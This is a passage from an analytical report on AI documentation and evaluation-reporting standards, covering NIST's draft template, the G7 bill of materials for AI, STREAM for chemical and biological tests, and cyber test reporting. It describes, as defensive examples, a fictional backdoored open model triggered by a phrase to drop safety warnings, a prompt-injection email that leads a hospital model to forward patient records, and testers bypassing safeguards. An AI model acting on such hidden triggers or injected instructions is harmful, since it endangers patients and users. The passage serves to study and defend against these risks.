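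All three items are still in the July draft, but developers can leave them out. The Chamber therefore got the flexibility it asked for, but not the deletions. NIST may have made the change for other reasons, since it had asked reviewers how strict the template should be in general.

In its *Business Software Alliance Comments* (2025), BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed sorting information by reader. Regulators conducting investigations would have the widest access, business customers would get enough technical detail to use a model, and the public would get a plain overview. BSA complained that the outline recognised these audiences but then put everything into a template for publication.

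This approach is reasonable for the fine details of training data, but it would work badly for safety tests because the public includes independent researchers who have no contract with the developer and no legal power to demand documents. These researchers are among the people best able to notice a flawed test, and a plain-language overview would not give them enough detail to do so.

The companies' main argument for a standard is that it would save effort. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, reports NIST's view that a ready-made template would help organisations too small to design their own. That seems right, and the default profile would give them a good checklist. BSA points out that larger companies already deal with model cards, system cards, disclosures under Californian law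 and EU templates, and asks NIST to show how its fields correspond to existing requirements. Without this, the standard would add to their paperwork. The July draft reserves an annex for its relationship to other ISO/IEC standards on AI, but it is still blank.

The template would save readers time only if developers filled in its fields. A common heading for test results doesn't much help someone comparing ten models if six of the documents leave it out.

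### How close existing model cards come

*Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) compares NIST's template with the documentation on Hugging Face. Bajcsy and Keyrouz work at NIST, but their paper doesn't represent the agency's views. They used the template from the September 2025 outline, so their results don't directly measure how well Hugging Face documentation matches the July draft.

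The researchers processed 1,576,152 documentation files from a site that listed about 2.3 million models in December 2025. For detailed comparisons, they took small samples, including 39 of the most downloaded or most liked models and 92 models that were more typical and had documentation.

One comparison counted a card as a match if at least a quarter of any one of its headings overlapped with a heading in the template. By this measure, 54% of the popular cards and 35% of the typical ones matched the model template. A stricter measure gave 44% and 29%. Bajcsy and Keyrouz describe a single matching heading as the lowest bar for compliance, and almost half of the popular cards did not meet it even on the more generous measure.

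A heading may also have nothing under it. "Information" and "needed" were among the most common words across all the files, probably because Hugging Face's template marks unfinished entries with "More Information Needed". If so, many developers have kept the standard headings but left the entries blank, and they might do the same with NIST's optional fields.

The researchers also tested whether cards that share more words with the template belong to models with more downloads. They ranked the models on both counts and calculated the correlation, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship:

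| Sample | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|
| 16 models spread across the whole range of downloads | 0.31 |
| The most downloaded models | −0.04 |
| Typical models with documentation (92) | 0.33 |

The first figure means little because it covers only 16 models, and its 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.7. For the 92 typical models, the interval is roughly 0.13 to 0.50, so there is probably a weak relationship. Bajcsy and Keyrouz suggest that the most popular models show no relationship because their developers have all invested enough in documentation.

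The weak relationship doesn't show that following the template attracts users. Longer cards tend to score higher on any word count, and developers may write longer cards for models they expect to be popular. The researchers counted words such as "dataset", "provide" and "use", so a card could score well without mentioning any risks.

One of their results is probably a mistake. They list 28 words from the template that supposedly appear in none of the Hugging Face files, and suggest that "reliability" is missing because it is still an open research problem. But the list also includes "which", "available" and "number". It is not believable that over 1.5 million files in English and other languages never use the word "available", so the list more likely reflects a text-processing error than a gap in what developers report.

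The study's larger aim is to keep NIST's template up to date by regularly comparing it with what developers write. Bajcsy and Keyrouz would keep people involved in each revision, which matters a great deal for safety. Word counts can show that developers want a field for numerical precision or a link to sample code, but they would be a poor guide to dangerous capabilities. Few of the models on Hugging Face need a cyber or biology test, and the developers of those that do may prefer not to mention one.

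## The G7 parts list for AI systems: the same fields for every component

An AI product that a hospital or bank buys usually contains much more than a model. It may also have a database, a second model that filters the answers, and dozens of ordinary software packages from companies the buyer doesn't know. NIST's draft does not cover whole systems. Cybersecurity agencies approach them through the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's parts, the parts inside those parts, and how they depend on each other.

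People need the list most when somebody finds a flaw in a part. A company with SBOMs can search them all at once instead of asking every supplier whether its product contains the flawed part. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies updated the general standard in July 2026. Under the *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, a buyer should be able to conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect a product if the flawed part isn't on its list. An incomplete list can therefore do harm, because a buyer may take a missing entry to mean that the product is unaffected.

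### Seven clusters

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which extends the software bill of materials (SBOM) to AI systems. The cybersecurity agencies of Germany, Italy, France, Canada, the US, the UK and Japan issued it in collaboration with the European Commission. The minimum elements are "not mandatory" and create no standard or law. They supplement the fields of an ordinary SBOM.

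There are 50 fields, which the working group calls elements, in seven clusters:

| Cluster | Fields | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Author of the list, date of the last update, digital signature |
| System-level properties | 9 | Components, flow of data between them, intended application area |
| Models | 13 | Identifier, hash value, description |
| Datasets | 10 | Provenance, sensitivity, licence |
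| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system, link to a list of hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, link to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics, operational performance |

The G7 list is a uniform template in the sense that every model has the same 13 fields, whether it sorts photographs or can write computer viruses. Datasets have a different set of fields.

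### Tracing a flawed base model

Suppose an attacker tampers with a download site's copy of Heron 2.1, a fictional open-weight model. The altered copy behaves normally until its input contains a certain phrase, then omits safety warnings from its answers. A hospital runs four AI products and has a parts list for each.

The security advisory gives the model's name and version, its identifier and the hash of the altered file. An identifier is a standard code used to look up the model in vulnerability databases. A hash is a short string that software calculates from a file. It is always the same for the same file, but changes if even one of the model's parameters is changed. The hospital can also use lineage, the record of which earlier models a model came from.

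| Product | Entry in its parts list | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Patient chatbot | Heron 2.1, with the hash of the altered file | Affected |
| Letter summariser | Heron 2.1, with the hash of the developer's clean file | Not affected |
| Appointment agent | Clinic-Assist 1.0, with a different hash. Lineage: fine-tuned from Heron 2.1 | Possibly affected |
| Symptom checker | A model that runs on its developer's servers. Hash and lineage unknown | Impossible to tell |

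Searching the model-name field for "Heron" would have raised a false alarm about the summariser and missed the appointment agent. Checking the hash rules out the summariser but can't identify the agent, because fine-tuning changes the parameters. The agent's lineage shows that it was built from Heron. The hidden behaviour may have survived the fine-tuning, so the hospital has to ask the agent's supplier which copy of Heron it started from. If the supplier had linked to a parts list for the original model, the hospital could have checked that model's hash itself.

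In real lists, a search for one hash might miss some products that use the same model. The working group's example for the hash field is a hash of "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts", so two suppliers could hash different files for the same model and list different hashes.

Lineage is even less reliable. The working group places it in a free-text field called "Model description", where a supplier could write only "based on a leading open model". The metadata cluster has a better field for it, which covers relationships between components and can record that one is largely derived from another. CISA's newer general list defines a dependency more narrowly, as a component that another needs to operate. A fine-tuned model can run without the original file, so a supplier that followed only CISA's definition might leave the original out.

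The symptom checker is the hardest case. Under the G7 guidance, a list's author who has no access to the model file should enter the hash as unknown. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology (a US think tank), notes that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. These fields will therefore often be empty for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields anyway and have suppliers record that the information is missing.

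CISA goes further and asks the author to state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld. Model cards and NIST's template would benefit from the same rule, because readers could tell whether a developer ran no cyber test or withheld the score.

The hospital could trace a poisoned dataset in much the same way, because datasets also have identifiers and hashes. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends that suppliers list these instead of the data itself. An auditor could then check whether two models used the same data without either supplier publishing it. This would ease some of the conflict between disclosure and confidentiality, although Friedman and Leiserson warn that very large or constantly changing datasets are difficult to hash.

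### Where a dangerous capability would go

None of the 50 fields is specifically for dangerous capabilities. The closest is "Model description", which covers the model's "capabilities, known limitations, and lineage". The working group's examples are the intended application area, known weaknesses, related models and software dependencies. For the invented model in the first section, which scored 60% on a biology test and completed 3 of 10 network attacks, a supplier could write:

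> General-purpose language model for writing, coding and research. May give incorrect answers. Not derived from another model.

This covers all three subjects but mentions neither test. A conscientious supplier could add the scores, baselines and elicitation methods, but software couldn't easily find them in free text, and other suppliers would report different details in a different order.

The fields in the security cluster are about protecting the AI system. They cover measures such as encryption, access controls and defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text that a model reads), along with certifications and links to known vulnerabilities. The example of a security metric under performance indicators is robustness against manipulation by outsiders. The 3 out of 10 doesn't belong there, because it measures how well the model attacks other systems. A model could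 resist every attempt to manipulate it and still be very useful to someone breaking into a hospital network. The other performance field covers things like uptime and response time.

A parts list could also link to test results, because the models cluster has a field for external references such as a model card or system card. This is sensible, but the reader gets only what the card contains. The lists that software generated for Hugging Face models were valid files, but most contained no safety risk assessment. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* therefore warns developers and users not to assume that a list is complete because it exists. Friedman and Leiserson count it as an advantage that buyers can easily check whether a list exists and is well formed. However, that ease also makes it tempting for buyers to check only the format.

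The working group considered a field for a system's level of autonomy or decision making, but left it out. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's note, calls this a point worth monitoring as companies deploy more AI agents. In the G7 text, the group accepts that autonomy matters for cybersecurity and that such a field could help people assess the impact of a damaging compromise. The group left the field out, it says, only because jurisdictions may deal with autonomy in different ways, including through safety requirements.

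The hospital would have needed this field. Suppose its chatbot only answers questions, while its appointment agent can cancel an operation without anyone's approval. The agent is the more urgent problem, even though the evidence that it is affected is weaker. The data-flow field would show that the agent is connected to the booking system, but not necessarily whether a person has to approve its actions there.

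The group had a reasonable case against a single grade for autonomy, since an agent's tools and permissions need a fuller description than "high" or "medium". But it could have asked suppliers whether the system can act without a person's approval, which most could answer in a sentence.

### Why the same fields suit identity

The case for using the same fields for every model is much stronger for fields that identify the model than for fields that describe its capabilities. Every model has a name, a maker and a version, and almost all exist as files. Biologists and network specialists need different facts to interpret a test score, but both need to know which model produced it, and they can learn that from the same few fields.

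The answers are also easy to verify. Anyone who applies the same algorithm to the same file will get the same hash, whereas experts could describe a model's capabilities very differently. CISA describes a "consistent, uniform structure" as the core of an SBOM, and argues that modern organisations use too much software to assess the risks by hand. If suppliers of cyber-capable models and suppliers of biology models used different identity fields, automatic searches would become harder and nobody would learn more about the risks.

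Friedman and Leiserson criticise G7 fields such as "security controls" as open-ended, and leave intended uses and safeguards for later because the industry has no common vocabulary for them. They suggest that lawmakers have officials consider 21 fields, most of them about the identity, origin and licensing of models and datasets. One field is for supporting documentation, such as evaluation reports and safety analyses. Their list would contain even less about capability than the G7's, but suppliers would be more likely to fill it in consistently.

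Good identity records would also make specialist reports more useful. A report on a biology test could include the hash of the model the developer tested, or an exact version number if the model runs only on the developer's servers. Anyone who later found that model in a product's parts list could use the hash or version number to find the report.

Identity fields are little help in finding risks that come from combining components. Suppose the hospital lets a model read incoming email and patient records and send messages. An outsider could then send an email with hidden instructions to forward the records. The model, the email software and the database might all work as their makers intended, and a search for known flaws in each would find nothing.

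The G7 list at least covers the system as well as its models. A careful security specialist could read the data-flow field, see a route from incoming email to patient records to outgoing messages, and recognise the danger, but only if they thought to look for it. Similarly, in the earlier example of a classifier that blocks 35 of a model's 40 harmful answers, the list would include both models and could mention the classifier as a security control, but it has no specific field for how often harmful answers get past the two together.

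Some combinations also exist only briefly. Friedman and Leiserson note that an agent may start up for one task, use outside tools and services, and then disappear. They accept that a parts list can show what a system is built from but can't fully capture how it behaves at a particular moment. The G7 working group also considers the list insufficient by itself, and wants organisations to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. The scanners and advisories would help the hospital with the altered copy of Heron, but much less with the email attack.

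### Getting suppliers to write the lists

A voluntary list helps only if suppliers produce it. Friedman and Leiserson divide the problem into supply and demand. Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs for years, so he is hardly neutral about them, but he has seen what held them back.

Companies and toolmakers need to agree on what an AI parts list must contain. Friedman and Leiserson doubt that the G7 document can serve as a baseline, because its fields are optional and the agencies wrote it without broad input from industry and other users. They want an independent non-profit organisation to bring developers, buyers, researchers and governments together to agree on a shorter list of fields. But companies might dismiss the work as an academic exercise if customers don't ask for the result.

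Demand for parts lists could come from government contracts, regulation or business customers. If each customer required a list before anyone had agreed on the contents, suppliers would have to produce a different version for each one, and might fight the requirement. Friedman and Leiserson would therefore start with a looser duty. A supplier would have to keep an inventory of its AI system's components, work out quickly whether a new flaw affects the system, and record what it doesn't know. But the inventory would stay inside the company, so customers would have to rely on the company's word or on an outside certifier.

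They propose running both efforts together on a timetable. In their model legislation, an official has 540 days to settle the minimum fields, and procurement rules must require the lists within another 180 days. Even on schedule, this would take almost two years.

US experience with ordinary SBOMs shows that the law can require them, but companies may resist. Morgan Lewis reports that since 2023, makers of internet-connected medical devices and similar "cyber devices" have had to include an SBOM in their applications to the Food and Drug Administration. The Commerce Department proposed that carmakers and importers submit parts lists under its rules on Chinese and Russian technology, but dropped the proposal after companies objected that the information was sensitive. Carmakers and importers must instead certify that they have investigated their supply chains, and keep the evidence in case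 the department asks for it.

Federal buyers have begun to create some demand for information about AI supply chains. The General Services Administration's contract clause for language-model systems, issued on 28 September 2026, includes duties to report model changes and security incidents. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), contractors remain responsible even when they don't control the underlying model. A contractor that builds on another company's model therefore has a reason to ask for supply-chain information before signing the contract.

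## STREAM: a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests

Model cards, NIST's draft and the G7 parts list leave developers to decide how to describe a test of a dangerous capability. STREAM, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", deals almost entirely with how to describe such tests. The first version, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, covers benchmarks of models' chemical and biological capabilities.

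STREAM's eight authors include staff of GovAI (a research group on AI governance), METR (which tests AI models for dangerous abilities) and SecureBio (which designs biology tests for them). They started from a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had written for analysing such tests. The three lead authors separately drafted expanded versions, and the group merged them. It then asked 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies for comments, and changed or dropped criteria that reviewers thought might expose sensitive information. Consulting these reviewers probably made the standard more practical, but it also gave companies a say in how outsiders would grade their reports.

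McCaslin and colleagues chose chemistry and biology because security experts have long studied chemical and biological weapons, and because there seems to be more agreement about which AI capabilities would be dangerous in these fields than in many others. They also had limited time, but they expect that extending the standard to cyber capabilities would be fairly easy.

STREAM grades the report on a test rather than the test itself. A low grade means that outsiders lack the information to judge the test properly, not that the model is dangerous. That information must be in the developer's own report. For example, if a benchmark's designers have published scores for human experts, the developer gets credit for those scores only if its report includes them. Readers then don't have to search through other papers to interpret a result.

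### The criteria

STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories, but some are alternatives, so no single test has to meet them all. Three criteria apply when people grade open-ended answers, and three others apply when an automatic grader does. Similarly, three apply to tests with a human baseline and two to tests without one. Merging the grading alternatives removes three criteria and merging the baseline alternatives removes two, which leaves 23. The later paper that applied STREAM to real reports uses both totals without explaining the difference, but these alternatives seem to be the reason.

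For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum requirement and a whole point for meeting a fuller one. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report adequate for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every applicable criterion. The half points give some credit to developers who have made an honest attempt.

The table separates what any test of a dangerous capability needs from what biology adds. McCaslin and colleagues don't make this division themselves.

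| Category | What any test needs | What biology adds |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The threat model, the score that would rule a capability in or out, a sample question | The type of pathogen or chemical, and a sample question with hazardous details removed |
| Test construction, grading and scoring (9) | Number of questions, answer format, changes to the designer's method, reliability of the grading | Graders trained in the right branch of science |
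| Elicitation (3) | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools, computing limits | Access to scientific databases and software |
| Performance (3) | Average or best score, uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions | Nothing specific |
| Baseline (5) | Who took the test for comparison, how long they had, what help they could use | The experts' specialism, and legal limits on testing people's knowledge of weapons |
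| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion, what would have changed it, forecasts, time for review, disagreements | Nothing specific |

The right-hand column is short because only the threat-model criterion requires facts that would make no sense in another field, such as whether the test concerns known or novel pathogens. Most of the other criteria would suit a cyber test if reworded. Under NIST's rules, a single profile for dangerous-capability tests could include nearly all of the criteria and add a few entries for biology. A biologist would still have to judge the answers, for example whether a written test can measure skills that people normally learn in the laboratory.

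A sample question reveals much more about a test than some of STREAM's other criteria do, and it is one of the easiest to supply. Developers can redact the dangerous parts. One of STREAM's fictional examples redacts the pathogen's name and the property to be enhanced, but readers can still see that the test demands a detailed laboratory protocol. The example also places the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty, so readers know that it is typical.

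Automatic graders of open-ended tests sometimes favour answers from models in their own family. STREAM's criteria therefore include whether anyone compared the automatic grades with those of human experts or another grader. In the fictional example, three microbiologists check 192 of 1,920 answers, and their grades correlate with the automatic ones at about 0.8.

The elicitation criteria help readers distinguish inability from refusal. A model with active safeguards may refuse a dangerous question that it could answer, so its score can understate what it would do for someone who bypasses them. Under STREAM, a report should state which safeguards were active, how hard the testers tried to bypass them and, where relevant, how much refusals affected the result.

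Averages can also hide high scores. The fictional model from the first section that averaged 47.3% under standard conditions reached 68.8% on its best run. Where one accurate answer could do serious harm, the best run may matter more than the average. The detailed checklist includes a question on whether developers have published the most worrying score they obtained under any condition. A developer that has withheld a higher score must therefore admit it, leave the question unanswered or lie.

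Human baselines need elicitation too, because if experts rush through a test for little money, their scores will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is. The 15 fictional experts get eight hours, internet access without AI tools, and $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores.

The interpretation criteria cover the developer's decision. Under one criterion, the developer reports how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, since a few hours would suggest that the results had little influence. Another covers disagreements. In the fictional report, three of eight team members object to the risk rating, and the developer explains what each of them thought and how it responded. A third covers how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it, or over 12 to 24 months if its weights are open.

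### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped to write the standard. The companies had published their reports between April and June, before STREAM existed, so the exercise measures ordinary practice rather than compliance. It also covers some of the best practice of the time, because other companies had published too little about their chemical and biological tests to compare, or no report at all.

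For most tests, two of the researchers separately scored every applicable criterion and wrote down their reasons. Because of time constraints, only one did so for the Gemini report. All three then discussed the scores, settling a few persistent disagreements by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies for comment.

For 16 of the 23 criteria, they found at least one test in one report that met at least the minimum. Eight criteria had at least one example that satisfied them fully. These figures describe an imaginary report that combines the best parts of all three. Real tests did much worse:

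| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The count of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA may be a mistake, because OpenAI used an open-ended version and at least 22 criteria apply to open-ended tests under STREAM's rules. ProtocolQA would still score higher than the long-form questions if it were scored out of 22 or 23.

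The o3 report gave details for one test that it left out for another, so OpenAI evidently knew how to report them. ProtocolQA may have been easier to describe because another organisation, FutureHouse, had already published the original version. A checklist would probably help with such inconsistency. It would also help companies copy each other's reporting practices. For a virology test, the Gemini report gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while the other two reports gave the baseline but no intervals.

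A checklist might help less with the seven criteria that none of the reports met. These included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The Claude Opus 4 report, for example, describes a private test with 33 questions on biological weapons. Without a sample question, readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps. A high score would be much more worrying if the test required planning.

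On the last of the three, Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests but had not said how they combined into an overall judgement. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons for weighing the evidence as a whole. They suggest that developers publish in advance a set of results that would indicate a higher risk, which they could later revise.

Other people might have scored the reports differently. Five people tried a draft of STREAM on two reports before it was published, and unclear criteria were then reworded. Neither paper's main text gives a figure for how often the scorers agreed, although developers following STREAM should report that figure when people grade a test. The list of what a report omits is also more useful than its total score, because the total weights every criterion equally. A report that omits its human baseline can score the same as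 one that omits the number of test runs, even though the first omission may mislead readers more.

### A virology test in two versions

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks models to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. According to OpenAI's report, o3 scored 59% on it, the same as the older o1 model. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the new model was no better at virology.

OpenAI had used a version in which each question has a single correct answer. SecureBio's recommended method is harder because the model has to select every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models this way, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

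To see why the versions can give such different results, suppose a model is given five possible explanations for a failed experiment, two of which are correct. In the harder version, it must choose both and no others. The single-answer version would include only one correct explanation, so a model that recognises just one of the two could pass that version and fail the harder one. Guessing is also less likely to succeed in the harder version. A random choice from five options is right 20% of the time, while a random choice among all 31 possible combinations is right about 3% of the time.

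Reed and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that the easier version may have reached the limit of what it could measure. OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, and none of the four scores has a reported confidence interval. Still, a nine-point difference on one version and none on the other is a good reason to doubt the claim that nothing had changed.

A criterion in the second category requires developers to report, and briefly explain, any change to the recommended method of a test that another organisation designed. OpenAI's report stated that it used single-answer questions, which meets the minimum requirement to describe the answer format, but it did not warn that the test's designer, SecureBio, recommended a harder method. OpenAI may have had an excuse, because SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out. The same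 report clearly explained its change of format for ProtocolQA.

Readers of such a warning would have known not to rely on the tie, but they wouldn't have learned the 35% and 44% figures, which came from running the harder version. To meet one criterion in the performance category, developers must either report what happened when they tried major variations on a test or explain why they tried none.

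This kind of omission is also hard to catch. The rule about changed methods applies only if the developer has changed something, so a report that leaves out a change looks the same as one with no changes to report. Only a reader who already knows the designer's method will notice the omission. McCaslin and colleagues admit that scorers will often miss breaches of such conditional rules.

The comparison paper has a similar problem. To show what the Gemini report lacked, Reed and colleagues added human expert scores to its chart. They concluded that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. On the virology test, however, the experts had taken a harder version than Gemini. The researchers disclose this in a note below the chart, but the comparison probably still overstates how well the model did against the experts.

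### Hazardous details

Some of the missing information could be dangerous to publish. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposed three levels of disclosure for biology tests. The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Besides information hazards, the Forum is concerned about attention hazards, where a report gives people the idea of misusing AI in a certain way even if it doesn't explain how.

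| Tier | Who receives the information | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Type of test, models tested, a redacted sample question, main results, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, elicitation techniques |
| 3 | The developer and others who must deal with the risk, sometimes including government | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private test sets |

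The tiers can explain some of the gaps in the 2025 reports but not others. The Frontier Model Forum puts elicitation techniques in the second tier, though it notes that many experts wanted them to be public and that the group couldn't agree. As a compromise, it suggests publishing the hours spent or the general approach, such as giving the model tools. STREAM asks for much more. But the Forum, like STREAM, recommends publishing a redacted sample question, and none of the three reports included one, even though they came from three of the Forum's founders (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google).

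The right tier can also depend on the result. Some experts told the Forum that a developer should be more open when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because there is less to hide and outsiders need to check the claim. If the model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall risk level. Withholding the details of an attack is sensible, but the public could then learn least about the tests of the most dangerous models.

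STREAM allows third-party attestation for sensitive details. A developer loses no credit for withholding a detail if its report includes a statement from an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, that has seen the detail. For example, a company could withhold the techniques it used to bypass its safeguards and ask an institute to confirm that the attempt was rigorous.

The value of an attestation depends on what the independent body did. It could make either of these invented statements about a developer's secret prompts:

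> We have received the withheld prompts.

> We read all the withheld prompts, repeated the test on 50 questions and obtained similar scores.

The first shows only that the prompts exist, while the second gives readers a reason to trust the result. STREAM requires the statement to be relevant to the missing information but doesn't specify how closely the body must examine that information. A future version could have the body state what it read, whether it repeated any tests, and whether the missing information would change the conclusion.

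### Meta's Code World Model report

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers an open-weight model for writing and reasoning about software, provides a more recent comparison on a few criteria. It is dated May 2026, but Meta accessed the report's web references in September 2025, so it may reflect somewhat older practice.

Meta's report describes elicitation in much more detail than STREAM found in the 2025 reports. It lists the settings for each model tested and prints the six system prompts (standing instructions to the model) that Meta tried on biology questions. On the virology test, the model's score ranged from 20.2% to 24.0% depending on the prompt. The report also gives refusal rates for each test and explains how Meta calculated its confidence intervals. It states that the virology test required multiple responses, which avoids the confusion over o3. It says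 that Meta used only the 101 text-based questions, but not how many questions the full test contains, which STREAM also calls for.

The human baselines are much weaker. On three of SecureBio's tests, Meta compares its model with experts as follows:

| Test | Meta's model (95% interval) | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 23.8% (± 6.2) | 22.0% (± 0.0) |
| Human pathogens | 31.2% (± 7.8) | 31.0% (± 0.0) |
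| Molecular biology | 32.7% (± 5.8) | 33.0% (± 0.0) |

The zeros can't be real measures of uncertainty, because another group of experts would almost certainly have scored differently. The report explains that the molecular biology figure is the median for biologists answering questions in their own fields, but it doesn't say how many took part, how long they had or what help they could use. Its descriptions of Meta's private biology tests also lack a sample question.

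Meta concludes that releasing the model is unlikely to add to the risk, because it performs no better than other open-weight models. STREAM allows comparisons of this kind but warns that they can have a ratchet effect, in which each new model may look harmless beside the last one while the general level of ability becomes dangerous. Meta's model roughly matched human experts on all three tests, and the strongest comparison model scored between 40.7% and 48.1%. Meta's biology section doesn't state an absolute score that would have led to a higher risk rating, so readers can't tell how far scores could rise from one model to the next before the rating changed.

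The report also shows that a test can be well described without being good. Meta says it didn't fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards or increase its dangerous abilities, because it assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in language models. Disclosing this is good practice and would earn credit under STREAM. But attackers could fine-tune an open-weight model themselves, and a group would need only one member who knew how. Meta says it intends to explore such fine-tuning in future tests.

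### SecureBio's own reports

An outside evaluator can publish its own findings instead of vouching for the developer's. SecureBio publishes a report or statement on the models it tests where it considers disclosure appropriate, so that companies can't take its findings out of context. It asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training, and discloses which versions it received and how long it had access to them. Before publication, a developer can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but can't have results removed because they are unfavourable.

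SecureBio also removes hazardous material and states whether the removals materially affect its conclusions. Developers' own reports would benefit from the same practice. To decide what is hazardous, SecureBio consults outside experts or uses a subset of the test prompts described in its *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. The subset contains the prompts that an AI model should refuse to answer for the general public. A fixed list leaves less room for case-by-case decisions that favour a company.

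For example, SecureBio assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filter for biological content switched off. The model scored higher than all the human experts on SecureBio's tests of expert knowledge. From these details, readers can tell that the filter didn't lower the score and that the testers had about a week.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* contains a more sensitive finding. A version of the model without the usual restrictions identified a way to get past certain systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA. SecureBio adds that the method would be inconvenient for a criminal to carry out. The passage in its public summary states the result and its significance without explaining the method, roughly as the Forum's tiers recommend.

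STREAM's rule that everything must be in the developer's document causes a problem when outside evaluators publish their own reports. The contents list of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card has separate entries for tests by SecureBio and by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If SecureBio's report gives details that the card leaves out, OpenAI would get no credit for them. A developer could solve this by copying the essential details into its own report, but dropping the outside report would be a mistake because the evaluator controls its contents.

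SecureBio has an interest in these arrangements. It helped write STREAM, designs tests that companies use, and accepts money from some of those companies to cover its costs. It discloses the funding and doesn't let payment depend on the results, but these assurances come from SecureBio itself.

### Beyond benchmarks

The GPT-5.5 result also points to a problem with a standard written for benchmarks. Once models outscore every expert, a test can no longer help rule out a dangerous ability, however well the developer reports it. STREAM allows developers to omit a human baseline in such cases if they explain why and offer another reference point, such as an expert panel's judgement of which scores would be worrying. But it matters more whether the model would help a real person in a real laboratory.

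Human uplift studies try to answer that question by giving people a difficult task, such as carrying out a laboratory procedure, with or without help from AI. STREAM v1 doesn't set criteria for these studies. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run them and offer only preliminary advice on what to report.

Much of that advice concerns problems that a benchmark doesn't have. Participants who are supposed to work without AI may use it at home. Those supposed to use it may not know they can upload a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. One person can contaminate shared equipment and ruin another's samples. For safety, researchers may replace a dangerous pathogen with a harmless substitute that is easier or harder to work with. They also can't recruit terrorists, so they have to decide which ordinary people resemble them closely enough. A company that uses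 its own employees will probably get a group with more technical skill than many attackers.

A report on an uplift study therefore needs to describe the participants as carefully as the model. It should state what counted as a novice, how the researchers recruited participants, what AI training participants received and how anyone checked that they followed the rules. These studies are also expensive, so many will be small. A small study that finds no significant benefit from AI may have had too few participants to detect one, so the report needs to state how large an effect the study could have missed.

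## Cyber capability reports: what they need beyond a benchmark score

Testers can't let a model help anyone make a real pathogen, so biology tests rely on written questions and harmless substitutes. Cyber tests can be more realistic, because a model can break into a practice network without hurting anybody. The results are more direct evidence of what the model can do, but they depend heavily on the network. Readers need to know how well the network was protected, what help the model had and whether anyone was trying to stop it.

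### Three kinds of test

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the tests developers use. It draws on discussions among the Forum's member companies, so it is a good but not independent guide to current practice.

The cheapest test to run is a set of written questions about computer security. It is easy to repeat and to use on many models, but a model that can explain an attack may be unable to carry one out. In capture-the-flag challenges, which are isolated hacking exercises, the model must find a weakness in a practice system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. On a cyber range, the model must link many steps into one attack on a network of several machines.

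A reader needs different details for each kind:

| Detail | Knowledge questions | Isolated exercises | Ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Web search, if any | Hacking tools and the software that runs the agent | The same, plus the model's access to the network at the start |
| Attempts | Number of runs, average or best score | Attempts at each exercise | Number of full runs and how far each one got |
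| Computing budget | Limit on reasoning, if any | Limit per exercise | Limit, time and cost per run |
| Human help | Hints in the prompt | Hints or corrections | Any guidance during the attack |
| Defenders | Not relevant | Usually none | Monitoring, response and any penalty for setting off alerts |
| Safeguards | On or off, and the refusal rate | On or off | On or off |

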